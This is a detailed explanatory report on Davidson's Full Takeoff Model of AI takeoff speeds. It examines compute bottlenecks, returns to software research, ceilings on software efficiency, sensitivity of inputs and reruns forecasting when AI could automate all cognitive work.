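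| Share reserved for experiments | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 625 | 25 | 5 |
| 30% | 123 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Davidson's guesses fit this formula with a ρ of about −0.4 for the economy and −0.26 for hardware. Both values mean milder bottlenecks than the −0.5 he prefers between different kinds of mental work. For software, a modest disagreement about ρ can change the ceiling more than tenfold.

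Any ceiling on research input rules out a singularity on fixed chips, whatever the value of r. Once research input stops rising, software improves as it would with a constant number of human researchers, and at r = 1.25 each doubling takes 1.74 times as long as the last. So the published simulation, as the summary describes it, can produce a burst of progress but not a software singularity in the strict sense. Suppose that people alone would have needed a year for the next doubling, and that AI researchers immediately raise research input to its ceiling. If the ceiling is 25, software becomes about 41 times as efficient in the first year. A ceiling of 11 gives a 16-fold improvement, and a ceiling of 100 gives about 220-fold. (A parallelization penalty of two-thirds, with r raised to match, reduces the 41 to about 19.) Davidson's forecast of less than a year from human-level to far superhuman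 AI already allows for experiments that need a lot of computing power.

The reserved share matters before full automation as well. With ρ at −0.5 and a share of 20%, these are the largest gains in research input that automation could bring:

| Share of mental tasks automated | No tasks reserved for experiments | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 8 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 64 | 11 |
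| 100% | no limit | 25 |

Early in takeoff, a shortage of computing power for experiments hardly slows software research, because the tasks that only people can do limit it more. By 75% automation, the share reserved for experiments has cut the possible gain to about a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

The stock of chips grows during takeoff, however. If world spending on chips grows 22% a year and operations per dollar grow 25%, as Davidson expects soon after wake-up, physical compute grows 47% a year and raises the ceiling about 1.6-fold each year. In a field with more AI researchers than it can use, software efficiency would then grow at 1.25 × 47%, or 59% a year, doubling every 14 months. That is far from explosive, though it is nearly twice the 31% that human research alone would sustain.

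### Could AI researchers get by with fewer experiments?

Researchers at Epoch AI raised the objection informally before anyone had data on it. They argued that ideas in machine learning are easy to come up with but expensive to test. If a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power, and most of the new ideas have to wait to be tested.

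Davidson replied in his 2025 article for Forethought that AI researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. He also doubted that economy-wide values of ρ should apply to AI research. One of the main estimates in the debate comes from a 2014 study of manufacturing plants by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Economists can measure how much more machinery a factory buys when it faces somewhat higher wages. But if AI took over research, labour would multiply by thousands while the supply of chips stayed the same, and a curve fitted to small changes could be badly wrong at that scale. The error could go in either direction, so this is more a reason to be uncertain about the ceiling than a reason to think it is high.

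In the formula, smaller and better-chosen experiments multiply E. If AI researchers can learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, the ceiling rises tenfold, but it doesn't disappear. For software to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to go on finding ways to learn more from the same amount of computing power.

How far researchers could get with limited computing power depends on whether small experiments predict large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and that more research could improve the methods. They also warn that small runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. A single small test would have understated the Transformer's advantage, which seems to grow with the size of the training run. But Gundlach's team measured that growth on tiny models, so a patient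 researcher might have predicted the benefit without a large run. Other improvements can be tested with hardly any training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut training time by 1%, and an engineer can test faster code by timing it.

The module's assumption that better algorithms never reduce the compute an experiment needs also looks too strict. If new software can train the same model with half the compute, an experiment that trains that model needs half as much. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency divides the compute needed per experiment by 2^b. The module sets b at 0. If b were 1, the number of experiments that could be run would grow as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling would vanish, and the old threshold of r = 1 would return, even with ρ below 0. If b is between 0 and 1, experiments eventually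 become the scarcer input and limit progress, and software accelerates only if r × b is above 1. With r at 1.25, b would have to be above 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a reason why b might be close to zero after all. An experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the laboratory's biggest training run. Better algorithms would then leave the number of useful experiments unchanged, because they make experiments more powerful but do the same for the run that the experiments have to imitate. A laboratory could escape this for a time by holding its best model at a fixed level of ability and training it with less and less compute, which would give it more AI researchers but not more capable ones.

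### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure directly how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of 0.67. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research no matter how many researchers are added. With σ below 1, algorithms in their model could improve explosively only if ideas were getting easier to find. That would mean a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

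They look at how companies' purchases change as prices change. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if the two are good substitutes, but that ratio should hardly have changed if each is nearly useless without the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

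In the first version, the input is raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. The second version instead counts how many experiments near the size of the company's largest models its research compute could run. Those models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even as each operation became cheaper. The same purchases now give a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

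Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 in the first column is below 1 rather than above it. Its standard error is 0.10, so it doesn't establish that a ceiling exists either. Even if σ were 0.89, the ceiling would hardly matter in practice. That σ corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, and with a share of 20%, research input could grow several hundred thousand-fold before it reached the limit.

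The estimates in the second column are less reliable than their consistency suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so relative prices can explain only differences in headcount. The estimate therefore depends on whether companies with equally large training runs employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive, which is a very indirect test of whether researchers can replace experiments.

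The other series are rough too. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Training compute comes from published models, which would put the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at around $30 million, compared with the reported $1 billion. A constant undercount wouldn't bias σ, but nobody knows whether it was constant. More fundamentally, companies were expanding everything at once because AI had become more promising, and 27 observations are too few to tell how much of the expansion was a response to prices. The estimates also treat all labour as alike, but AI systems doing research might think faster or plan experiments better than anyone a company could hire.

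Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Their result helps locate the disagreement more than it resolves it. A ceiling is likely if informative experiments must grow along with the largest models, and much less likely if they don't have to.

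Papers from 2026 do not settle the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model a shortage of experimental compute as one of several shortages that could weaken the effect of AI labour on algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

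Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues want them to report a breakdown of their research spending, which would replace the assumed ratio of one third with real figures. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A laboratory could, for instance, give similar teams different amounts of computing power for the same research problem and compare their progress, which can't be done with data from a decade of rising budgets.

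## What limits how efficient software can become?

Even with more experiments, software could not improve forever. As Davidson and Houlden put it, no algorithm will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. The model's law of research has no such limit. If r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes one month, the law implies that AI-run research on fixed chips would make software infinitely efficient in less than eight months. The results become absurd before then, since 120 doublings of software efficiency would shrink the training run of 10^36 operations in Davidson's central scenario to a single operation. An r below 1 only postpones the problem, because efficiency still grows without end.

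The Full Takeoff Model therefore sets a maximum for software efficiency and lowers r as efficiency approaches it. Open Philanthropy's published summary mentions this in a footnote, without a number or formula. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says more about the equivalent assumption for hardware, which is that r falls towards zero as operations per dollar approach physical limits. He describes this as a cautious addition to the law of research.

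Bio Anchors also sets a maximum for software efficiency, but only as the point where a trend ends. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it takes 25 years to reach a maximum 3 orders of magnitude away and a century to reach one 12 away. The maximum matters far more in the Full Takeoff Model, because AI systems doing research could cover much of that distance in months.

### How r falls

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model has an exact rule. Each time software efficiency doubles, they subtract the same amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the maximum. If r starts at r₀ and the maximum is N doublings away, then after n doublings

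r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

When software has gone through half the doublings between its starting efficiency and the maximum, r has halved. Progress stops at the maximum because each doubling takes a growing multiple of the research that the previous one took. That multiple is 1.74 when r is 1.25, 3 when r is 0.63, and about 1,000 when r is 0.1.

Computer hardware offers some evidence that returns fall. Davidson estimates that r for hardware was 7.1 from 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 from 2008 to 2018, although his preferred figure, from graphics chips, is 5.2. Davidson and Houlden add that returns diminish faster in most fields than in AI software, so software may come to resemble the others. Neither observation shows that r falls in a straight line. Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if further gains require enormous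 experiments, or they might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

### How much progress remains before r falls below 1?

Under this rule, r reaches 1 when software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance. This fraction is one-fifth if r₀ is 1.25 and three-fifths if r₀ is 2.5.

In a variant of their model that starts from today's AI, Davidson and Houlden put the limit 9 to 19 orders of magnitude above current software efficiency, with a midpoint of 14. If r is 1.25 today, it falls to 1 when software is about 630 times (2.8 orders of magnitude) as efficient as it is now. Reaching that point would take about 21 years at the 31% growth rate that Davidson expected from human research after wake-up. It would take less than 6 years at a threefold gain per year, which is closer to recent measurements of language models.

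A software singularity could therefore become impossible before AI takes over the research. Davidson's central scenario, published in 2023, reaches full automation in 2044. Partial automation would use up the 2.8 orders of magnitude sooner than human research alone. Today's r would have to be about 1.56 for r to still be 1.25 after that much progress. Davidson and Houlden start this variant with an r of 1.7, which leaves 5.8 orders of magnitude before r falls to 1.

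In 2023, Davidson put the chance of a "software-only singularity" at about 65%. He called it temporary because he expected the acceleration to end as returns worsened.

### When the ceiling matters

A distant ceiling slows software progress only slightly while people do most of the research. Suppose efficiency rises about 30-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, in that period. If the ceiling was 12 orders of magnitude away at the start, r falls from 1.25 to 1.09. Cumulative research growing at 25% a year then improves software by 27% a year instead of 31%. If the ceiling was only 3 orders of magnitude away, r halves and software growth drops to 16% a year. The ceiling isn't among the seven inputs that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed.

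It determines how far software can go after full automation. The table applies the rule to AI-run research on a fixed stock of chips, assuming that r is 1.25 when AI takes over and that the first doubling takes one month. It leaves out the parallelization penalty and any shortage of experiments. The three distances are the bottom, middle and top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the distance left when AI takes over AI research.

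| Orders of magnitude to the limit | Gain before r falls to 1 | Fastest doubling | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16-fold | 21 days | 3,500-fold | 15,000-fold |
| 11 | 160-fold | 16 days | 86,000-fold | 1.4 million-fold |
| 16 | 1,600-fold | 13 days | 1.5 million-fold | 90 million-fold |

Even with the most distant limit, progress never gets much more than twice as fast as it was at the start. Doublings begin to take longer once r falls below 1, but they are still quick at that point, so most of the first year's gain comes after it. Without more chips, software progress also stalls well short of the limit. In the middle row, software has covered about 6 of the 11 orders of magnitude to the limit after two years, and the 24th doubling takes more than three years.

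These results depend heavily on r. If r is 2.5 when AI takes over software research and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, efficiency rises by 10 orders of magnitude in less than four months. At its fastest, efficiency doubles in under two hours, which is hard to take literally because a laboratory has to train and test each new system.

How r falls matters just as much. If r stayed at 1.25 until the last order of magnitude, software efficiency would improve by 10 orders of magnitude in under eight months, compared with about 5 in a year under the straight-line rule. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that a singularity could bring software close to physical limits within months of full automation. Under the straight-line rule, that requires an r well above his best guess of 1.25.

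### How far away are the limits?

Physics limits how efficient chips can become. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If an operation erases about 10 bits, a chip could do at most about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so conventional computing could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

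Nobody has a comparable law for software. Davidson and Houlden instead start from the human brain and ask how much more efficiently an AI could learn than a person can.

They assume that a brain does 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person becomes an expert after about 10^24 operations. They then suppose that training the first AI that can take over AI research takes 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest laboratory could manage by 2030. If this AI gets as much research out of each operation as a human expert does, its training was 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty about both figures, they put the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

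Human learning isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it, with a guess for each:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
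| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is based on the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which suggests about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable connection. A brain has about 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years, so by this rule people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that, if the same law applied to brains, a better balance between size and experience would reduce the compute needed by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

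The physical constraints in the fourth row include slow signals between distant parts of the brain. Another constraint is that a connection in the brain can change only in response to nearby activity, whereas training an artificial network adjusts all its connections together.

Multiplying the seven gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Their simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely.

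Forethought estimates about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that training a future GPT-6 will take 10^29 operations, 5 orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, and then adds the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. The two estimates agree largely because they share that second step.

### Is the brain a good guide?

The starting figure of 10^15 operations a second is only a typical estimate. Brains don't perform arithmetic as chips do, and Davidson doubts how meaningful the number is. If the true equivalent were 100 times higher, human learning would be 100 times less efficient than the calculation assumes, and the gap between AI and people would shrink by 2 orders of magnitude.

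Counting only a lifetime of learning may also make the brain look more efficient than it is. Evolution had already shaped the brain's structure and ways of learning, and AI developers may need a lot of computation to find equally good designs. Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which holds about 10^9 bits, too few to specify 10^14 connections one by one. But a short set of instructions can still describe a very good learning method.

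The Chinchilla rule is an even weaker guide to brains, because researchers derived it from language models and a brain may need a completely different balance between size and experience. This row accounts for 5 of the 14 orders of magnitude at the top of the range.

Chips also have constraints that brains lack, such as the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. Evolution could adapt the brain's structure and its learning methods to each other over millions of years, while AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to fit their software to the hardware they had.

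Davidson and Houlden are themselves sceptical because gains on this scale would far exceed any on record. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of GPT-2 improved 100-fold in three years, and they know of no example of a much larger gain. Even the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 is only 4.3 orders of magnitude. The record is too short to rule out a distant limit, though, and Davidson and Houlden think some of their seven gains could be larger than they allowed.

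The top of the range, 16 orders of magnitude, makes sense only for improvements in what AI can do with a given amount of training compute. Cutting a training run of 10^28 operations by that much would leave 10^12, which a single Nvidia A100 chip can do in about a hundredth of a second and which is too few to train an AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden therefore mean that better software could make an AI trained with 10^28 operations as capable as one that would otherwise have needed up to 10^44. They expect a much lower limit on how far software can reduce the compute needed to train the same AI.

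The Full Takeoff Model uses one number for both kinds of progress, so its ceiling can't be right for both. A high ceiling may be reasonable for how capable AI could become after full automation, but it would greatly overstate how much a laboratory could reduce the compute needed to retrain an AI it already has.

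## Which of the model's results depend most on the software module?

An input to the module can have a large effect on one of the model's results and very little on another. The ceiling, for example, matters mainly after full automation. The simulation gives a date when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, a takeoff time for the economy, a takeoff time for AI research itself, and a growth path after full automation.

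While people do nearly all the research, software progress depends only on the product of r and the growth rate of research. Once AI systems expand the research effort, r also matters separately from that product. A tenfold increase in cumulative research adds 1.25 orders of magnitude to software efficiency if r is 1.25, and 2.5 orders if r is 2.5. The model's dates therefore depend mostly on the product, growth after full automation depends mostly on r itself, and takeoff time depends on both.

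### Why dates move more than takeoff time

A higher r speeds up software progress from the first year of the simulation, so AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them both arrive sooner. Takeoff time, the interval between the two, changes only by the difference between their shifts.

Davidson has a toy model that leaves out AI's help and makes the arithmetic simple. It starts from a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. Developers can cover one of them by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. Better software, better chips and more chip production must cover the other three, at a combined pace of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Takeoff then lasts

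3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years

which he rounds to 8. Software growth of 31% a year supplies about 0.14 of the 0.4. Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 doubles that part, which lifts the pace to about 0.54 and cuts takeoff to about 5.6 years.

The same calculation also works for the years before takeoff. Suppose that AI able to do 20% of tasks is still 6 orders of magnitude away, and that the pace is the same throughout:

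| | r = 1.25 | r = 2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | 15.0 | 11.2 | −3.8 |
| Years until AI can do all tasks | 22.5 | 16.8 | −5.7 |
| Takeoff time | 7.5 | 5.6 | −1.9 |

All the time spans shrink by a quarter, but the date of full automation moves earlier by three times as much as takeoff time shortens, because most of the time until full automation passes before takeoff begins.

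In the full simulation, a higher r also brings wake-up forward, so spending accelerates earlier. Davidson estimates that a less cautious assumption about software progress would bring full automation forward by 2 to 5 years and speed up takeoff. One such assumption is setting r to 2.5, which undoes his halving of the image-recognition estimate and would bring full automation forward by roughly 3 years.

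Three years is small compared with the uncertainty about the date. In the simulated runs summarised in *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, the median date for full automation is 2043, but a tenth of the runs reach it before 2030 and a fifth reach it after 2070. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, and this two-year difference between versions of the model is almost as large as the effect of the change in r.

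Training requirements do more to set the date. Davidson compared three scenarios with Bio Anchors, widening the gap as the requirement rose:

| Effective operations to train fully capable AI | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

In the Full Takeoff Model, each extra order of magnitude in the training requirement delays full automation by about two years. Doubling r has about the same effect on the date as lowering the training requirement by 1 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows the requirement to within 2.5 orders of magnitude, so evidence about it would improve a forecast of the date more than a better estimate of r would.

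### How much of takeoff's speed comes from software?

Davidson reached his headline takeoff time of about 3 years in stages:

| Calculation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full simulation, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full simulation with AI's help | 5 years |
| Randomly sampled inputs, which have a smaller typical gap | 4 years |
| The same, with AI research possibly easier to automate | 3 years |

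The largest change comes from AI's help with software research, chip design and the economy.

Figures from the slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* allow a rough comparison of AI's help with software and its help with hardware. AI's help doubles software's contribution from 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and that of cheaper computing from 0.1 to 0.2, and a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years to cross. Takeoff would last 3.9 years if software had stayed at 0.4, and 2.9 years if cheaper computing had stayed at 0.1. By this calculation, AI's help with software shortens takeoff by about 14 months, and its help with hardware shortens it by less than three.

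A footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the summary has a formula that reproduces the fall from 12 years to 5 surprisingly well. Let x be the share of the journey to full automation that remains, so that x falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help, x falls at a constant speed, and the last 80% of the journey takes 0.8 units of time. With AI's help, the speed is 1/x, so progress is twice as fast at the halfway point and ten times as fast when a tenth remains. The last 80% then takes

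0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units

which is 2.5 times quicker.

In the formula, the first half of takeoff, from x = 0.8 to x = 0.4, takes 0.24 of the 0.32 units, or three-quarters of the time. Progress becomes really fast only after that, so r's effect on the final burst can shorten only the last quarter. The formula doesn't include r, λ or chips, however, so its close match with the simulation may be partly luck.

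### The range of simulated takeoffs

Epoch ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, and then again with the typical training requirement lowered from 10^36 to about 10^31 effective operations. Davidson reports takeoff times, in years, for the runs that reach full automation by 2100. "Research" here covers both software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Economy | Research | Economy, lower requirement | Research, lower requirement |
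|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

Lowering the requirement brings the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years, from 2043 to 2034, but has little effect on how quickly AI takes over research. Median takeoff shortens by 1.2 years in the economy and by only 0.6 in research. Among the fastest fifth of runs, research takeoff doesn't shorten at all.

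Subtracting the published median dates gives the wrong median takeoff time. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median dates for 20% automation and full automation are 2038.3 and 2043.3, which are 5 years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. The difference between two medians isn't the same as the median difference, and a minority of very long takeoffs stretches the distribution. Subtracting the average dates works better, since they are also 5 years apart and the average takeoff is 5.1 years.

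Davidson's personal forecast is wider than the simulated range. For the economy, he puts a 10% chance on a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance on one longer than 20 years. His median for research is 5 years. He adjusted the simulated percentiles by eye, adding about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent.

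### How the inputs rank

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others at his best guess. For r this means going from 0.8 to 5. He lists seven inputs in order of their effect on takeoff speed:

| Rank | Input | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute needed for full automation | The distance from today's AI to full automation |
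| 2 | Effective compute gap | The distance from 20% to 100% |
| 3 | Parallelization penalty, λ | Software and hardware research |
| 4 | Returns to software research, r | Software research only |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Software and hardware research |
| 6 | Substitution parameter, ρ | Research that AI has partly automated |
| 7 | How far extra thinking time can replace training | Which tasks AI can do after a given training run |

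The ceiling on software efficiency is not on the list. Four of the seven inputs shape research, but only r belongs to software alone.

Training requirements come first partly because they limit the gap. If fully capable AI needs only 100 times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap can't exceed 2 orders of magnitude. With a low requirement, AI also reaches the 20% point while any one training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. In an example from *Takeoff speeds report*, one company could then buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and make its next run 100 times larger. That would cross a gap of 2 orders of magnitude without any improvement in software. Davidson attributes most takeoffs of less than a year to small gaps crossed by this kind of purchase, and to the chance that AI has already automated much of AI research when takeoff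 begins.

The toy model shows why the gap outranks r. These are takeoff times in years, with one order of magnitude again coming from a larger share of chips:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | r = 0.8 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.5 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 20 | 17.5 | 13 | 8.7 |

Varying r across its whole range changes takeoff by about 5 years when the gap is 4. Widening the gap from 2 to 8 changes it by 15 years when r is 1.25.

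Raising r and narrowing the gap both shorten takeoff, but only raising r makes full automation arrive earlier.

Davidson's ranking combines how strongly takeoff responds to an input with how uncertain he is about that input. The top of his range for r is more than six times the bottom. If better measurements narrowed that range to between 1 and 1.5, r would rank lower, even though takeoff would respond to it just as strongly.

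The third place of λ needs more caution, because it probably overstates the parameter's importance for software. Historical data mostly fix the product r × λ, so a forecaster who lowers λ ought to raise r to match. With r at 1.25 and human research growing 25% a year, lowering λ alone from 1 to two-thirds cuts long-run software growth from 31% to 21%, a change there is no historical reason to expect. Raising r to match would keep growth at 31%. The penalty also slows hardware research in the simulation, which raises its rank further.

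### What changing one input at a time misses

Epoch AI calls its ranking of inputs a "superficial sensitivity analysis". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's draft explained that the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so a test that holds the others at their best guesses may mislead. In the table above, for example, doubling r from 1.25 saves about 7 months if the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, and more than 4 years if the gap is 8.

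The reviewer asked for each input's average effect across all plausible values of the others, the joint effect of each pair of inputs, and the correlation between each input and takeoff time across the simulated runs. The correlations wouldn't isolate each input's effect, because the sampled inputs move together. Runs with a low training requirement also tend to have a small gap and fast-growing investment, so the correlation for training requirements would partly reflect the effects of the other two. The published ranking is still based on changing one input at a time.

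The correlations are uncertain too. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy, Davidson thinks he made them too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. But his sampled values never go beyond the cautious and aggressive limits, which makes the extremes too mild. The instructions for Epoch's code instead describe those limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If that were right, one run in twenty would have an r above 5.

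The ranking leaves out some assumptions because they are built into the code, including the curve that links training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The code calculates the whole curve from the training requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. In the central scenario, AI can do 5% of tasks after about 10^30.6 effective operations and 50% after about 10^33.7. If a user makes the hardest tasks harder but keeps the 20% point fixed, the code makes the easiest tasks easier, and wake-up comes sooner.

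Evidence that the last tasks need more compute doesn't seem to imply that the first ones need less. One critic rewrote the curve to keep the early tasks where they were. For a requirement of 10^39 and a gap of 7 orders of magnitude, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. That difference is larger than the effect of doubling r in the toy model with a gap of 4, and it comes from a rule that Davidson chose partly for convenience.

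*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also disputes the size of the gap. Davidson took a kind of average of several estimates, including comparisons between larger and smaller brains. Because machines' abilities are so uneven, the reviewer regards many of these estimates as minimum values, which would put the best estimate close to the largest minimum. If the gap were 6 orders of magnitude instead of 4, takeoff in the toy model would last 12.5 years.

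The reviewer also criticized the software module directly, arguing that some algorithms help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues later found. Using published measurements of LSTMs and Transformers, the reviewer calculated that an improvement of this kind would be worth about 150 times more in a training run of 10^36 operations than in one of 10^24. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 150 equals more than five years of progress, so a single wrong assumption about scale could move the date as much as doubling r would. However, the calculation extends a measured trend by 12 orders of magnitude.

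The reviewer thought takeoff would probably be sooner and faster than Davidson expected, for a reason that involved software but not r. A new technique, comparable to getting language models to reason step by step, might suddenly make AI much more capable, and a smooth law of research can't represent such a jump. If progress did follow the model, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than forecast, because the model's assumed gap might be too small.

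These tests compare the model only with itself, so they can't show whether it is right. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 and checking it against the following decade, and looking for surprising predictions that people could test by about 2027. Starting in 2012 would be a useful test, although Davidson chose some of the inputs using data from those years.

### Rerunning the model with faster progress

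By early 2025 the model's inputs were clearly out of date. A forecaster who reran it that year made two main changes, the first to the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. The original settings had it growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's newer measurements implied about 12-fold, combining a 4-fold increase in physical compute with a 3-fold improvement in algorithms. The assumed rate of software progress rose from about 1.2-fold a year to 3-fold, which accounts for more than half of the total increase in the growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

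The second change lowered the training requirement. The forecaster guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that training them took roughly 10^27 effective operations. From that point, the forecaster followed the model's curve up to full automation and got a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 effective operations, instead of 10^36.

| Settings | Full automation |
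|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster progress only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(The original date is earlier than the 2044 in Davidson's central scenario, probably because the website's default settings let AI systems make up for less training by thinking longer.)

Separately, the two changes save about 5 and 8 years, but together they save about 11 rather than 13, because faster progress saves less time when less progress is needed. A ranking based on changing one thing at a time can't show this interaction.

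The date moved by 11 years, but the period between wake-up and full automation shrank only from about 4 years to 2 or 3, because faster software and hardware also bring wake-up forward.

The weakest input is the 2.5% estimate of the automated share. The forecaster based it partly on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In those tests, the best AI systems of late 2024 did about as well on research engineering problems as experts given four hours, but such scores are a poor guide to the automated share. The forecaster considered 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. Combining that range with different assumptions about the gap and future progress gave dates from 2026 to about 2035.

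In the rerun, the forecaster kept r at 1.25 and got a 3-fold improvement in software each year by making the inputs to software research grow 2.4-fold a year. An r of 2.5 with inputs growing 1.55-fold would have given the same improvement. The two settings produce nearly the same forecast until AI does a substantial share of the research, so we can learn very little about r from a good match with recent software progress. The forecasts differ greatly once AI expands the research effort.

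Daniel Kokotajlo reached a similar date with different inputs when the model came out in 2023. He lowered the training requirement to 3 × 10^29, narrowed the gap to 2 orders of magnitude and raised r to 2.5, although he treated the last two changes as optional. In his run, AI did 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a singularity followed in mid-2028. Forecasts of 2028 can therefore use values of r that differ by a factor of two.

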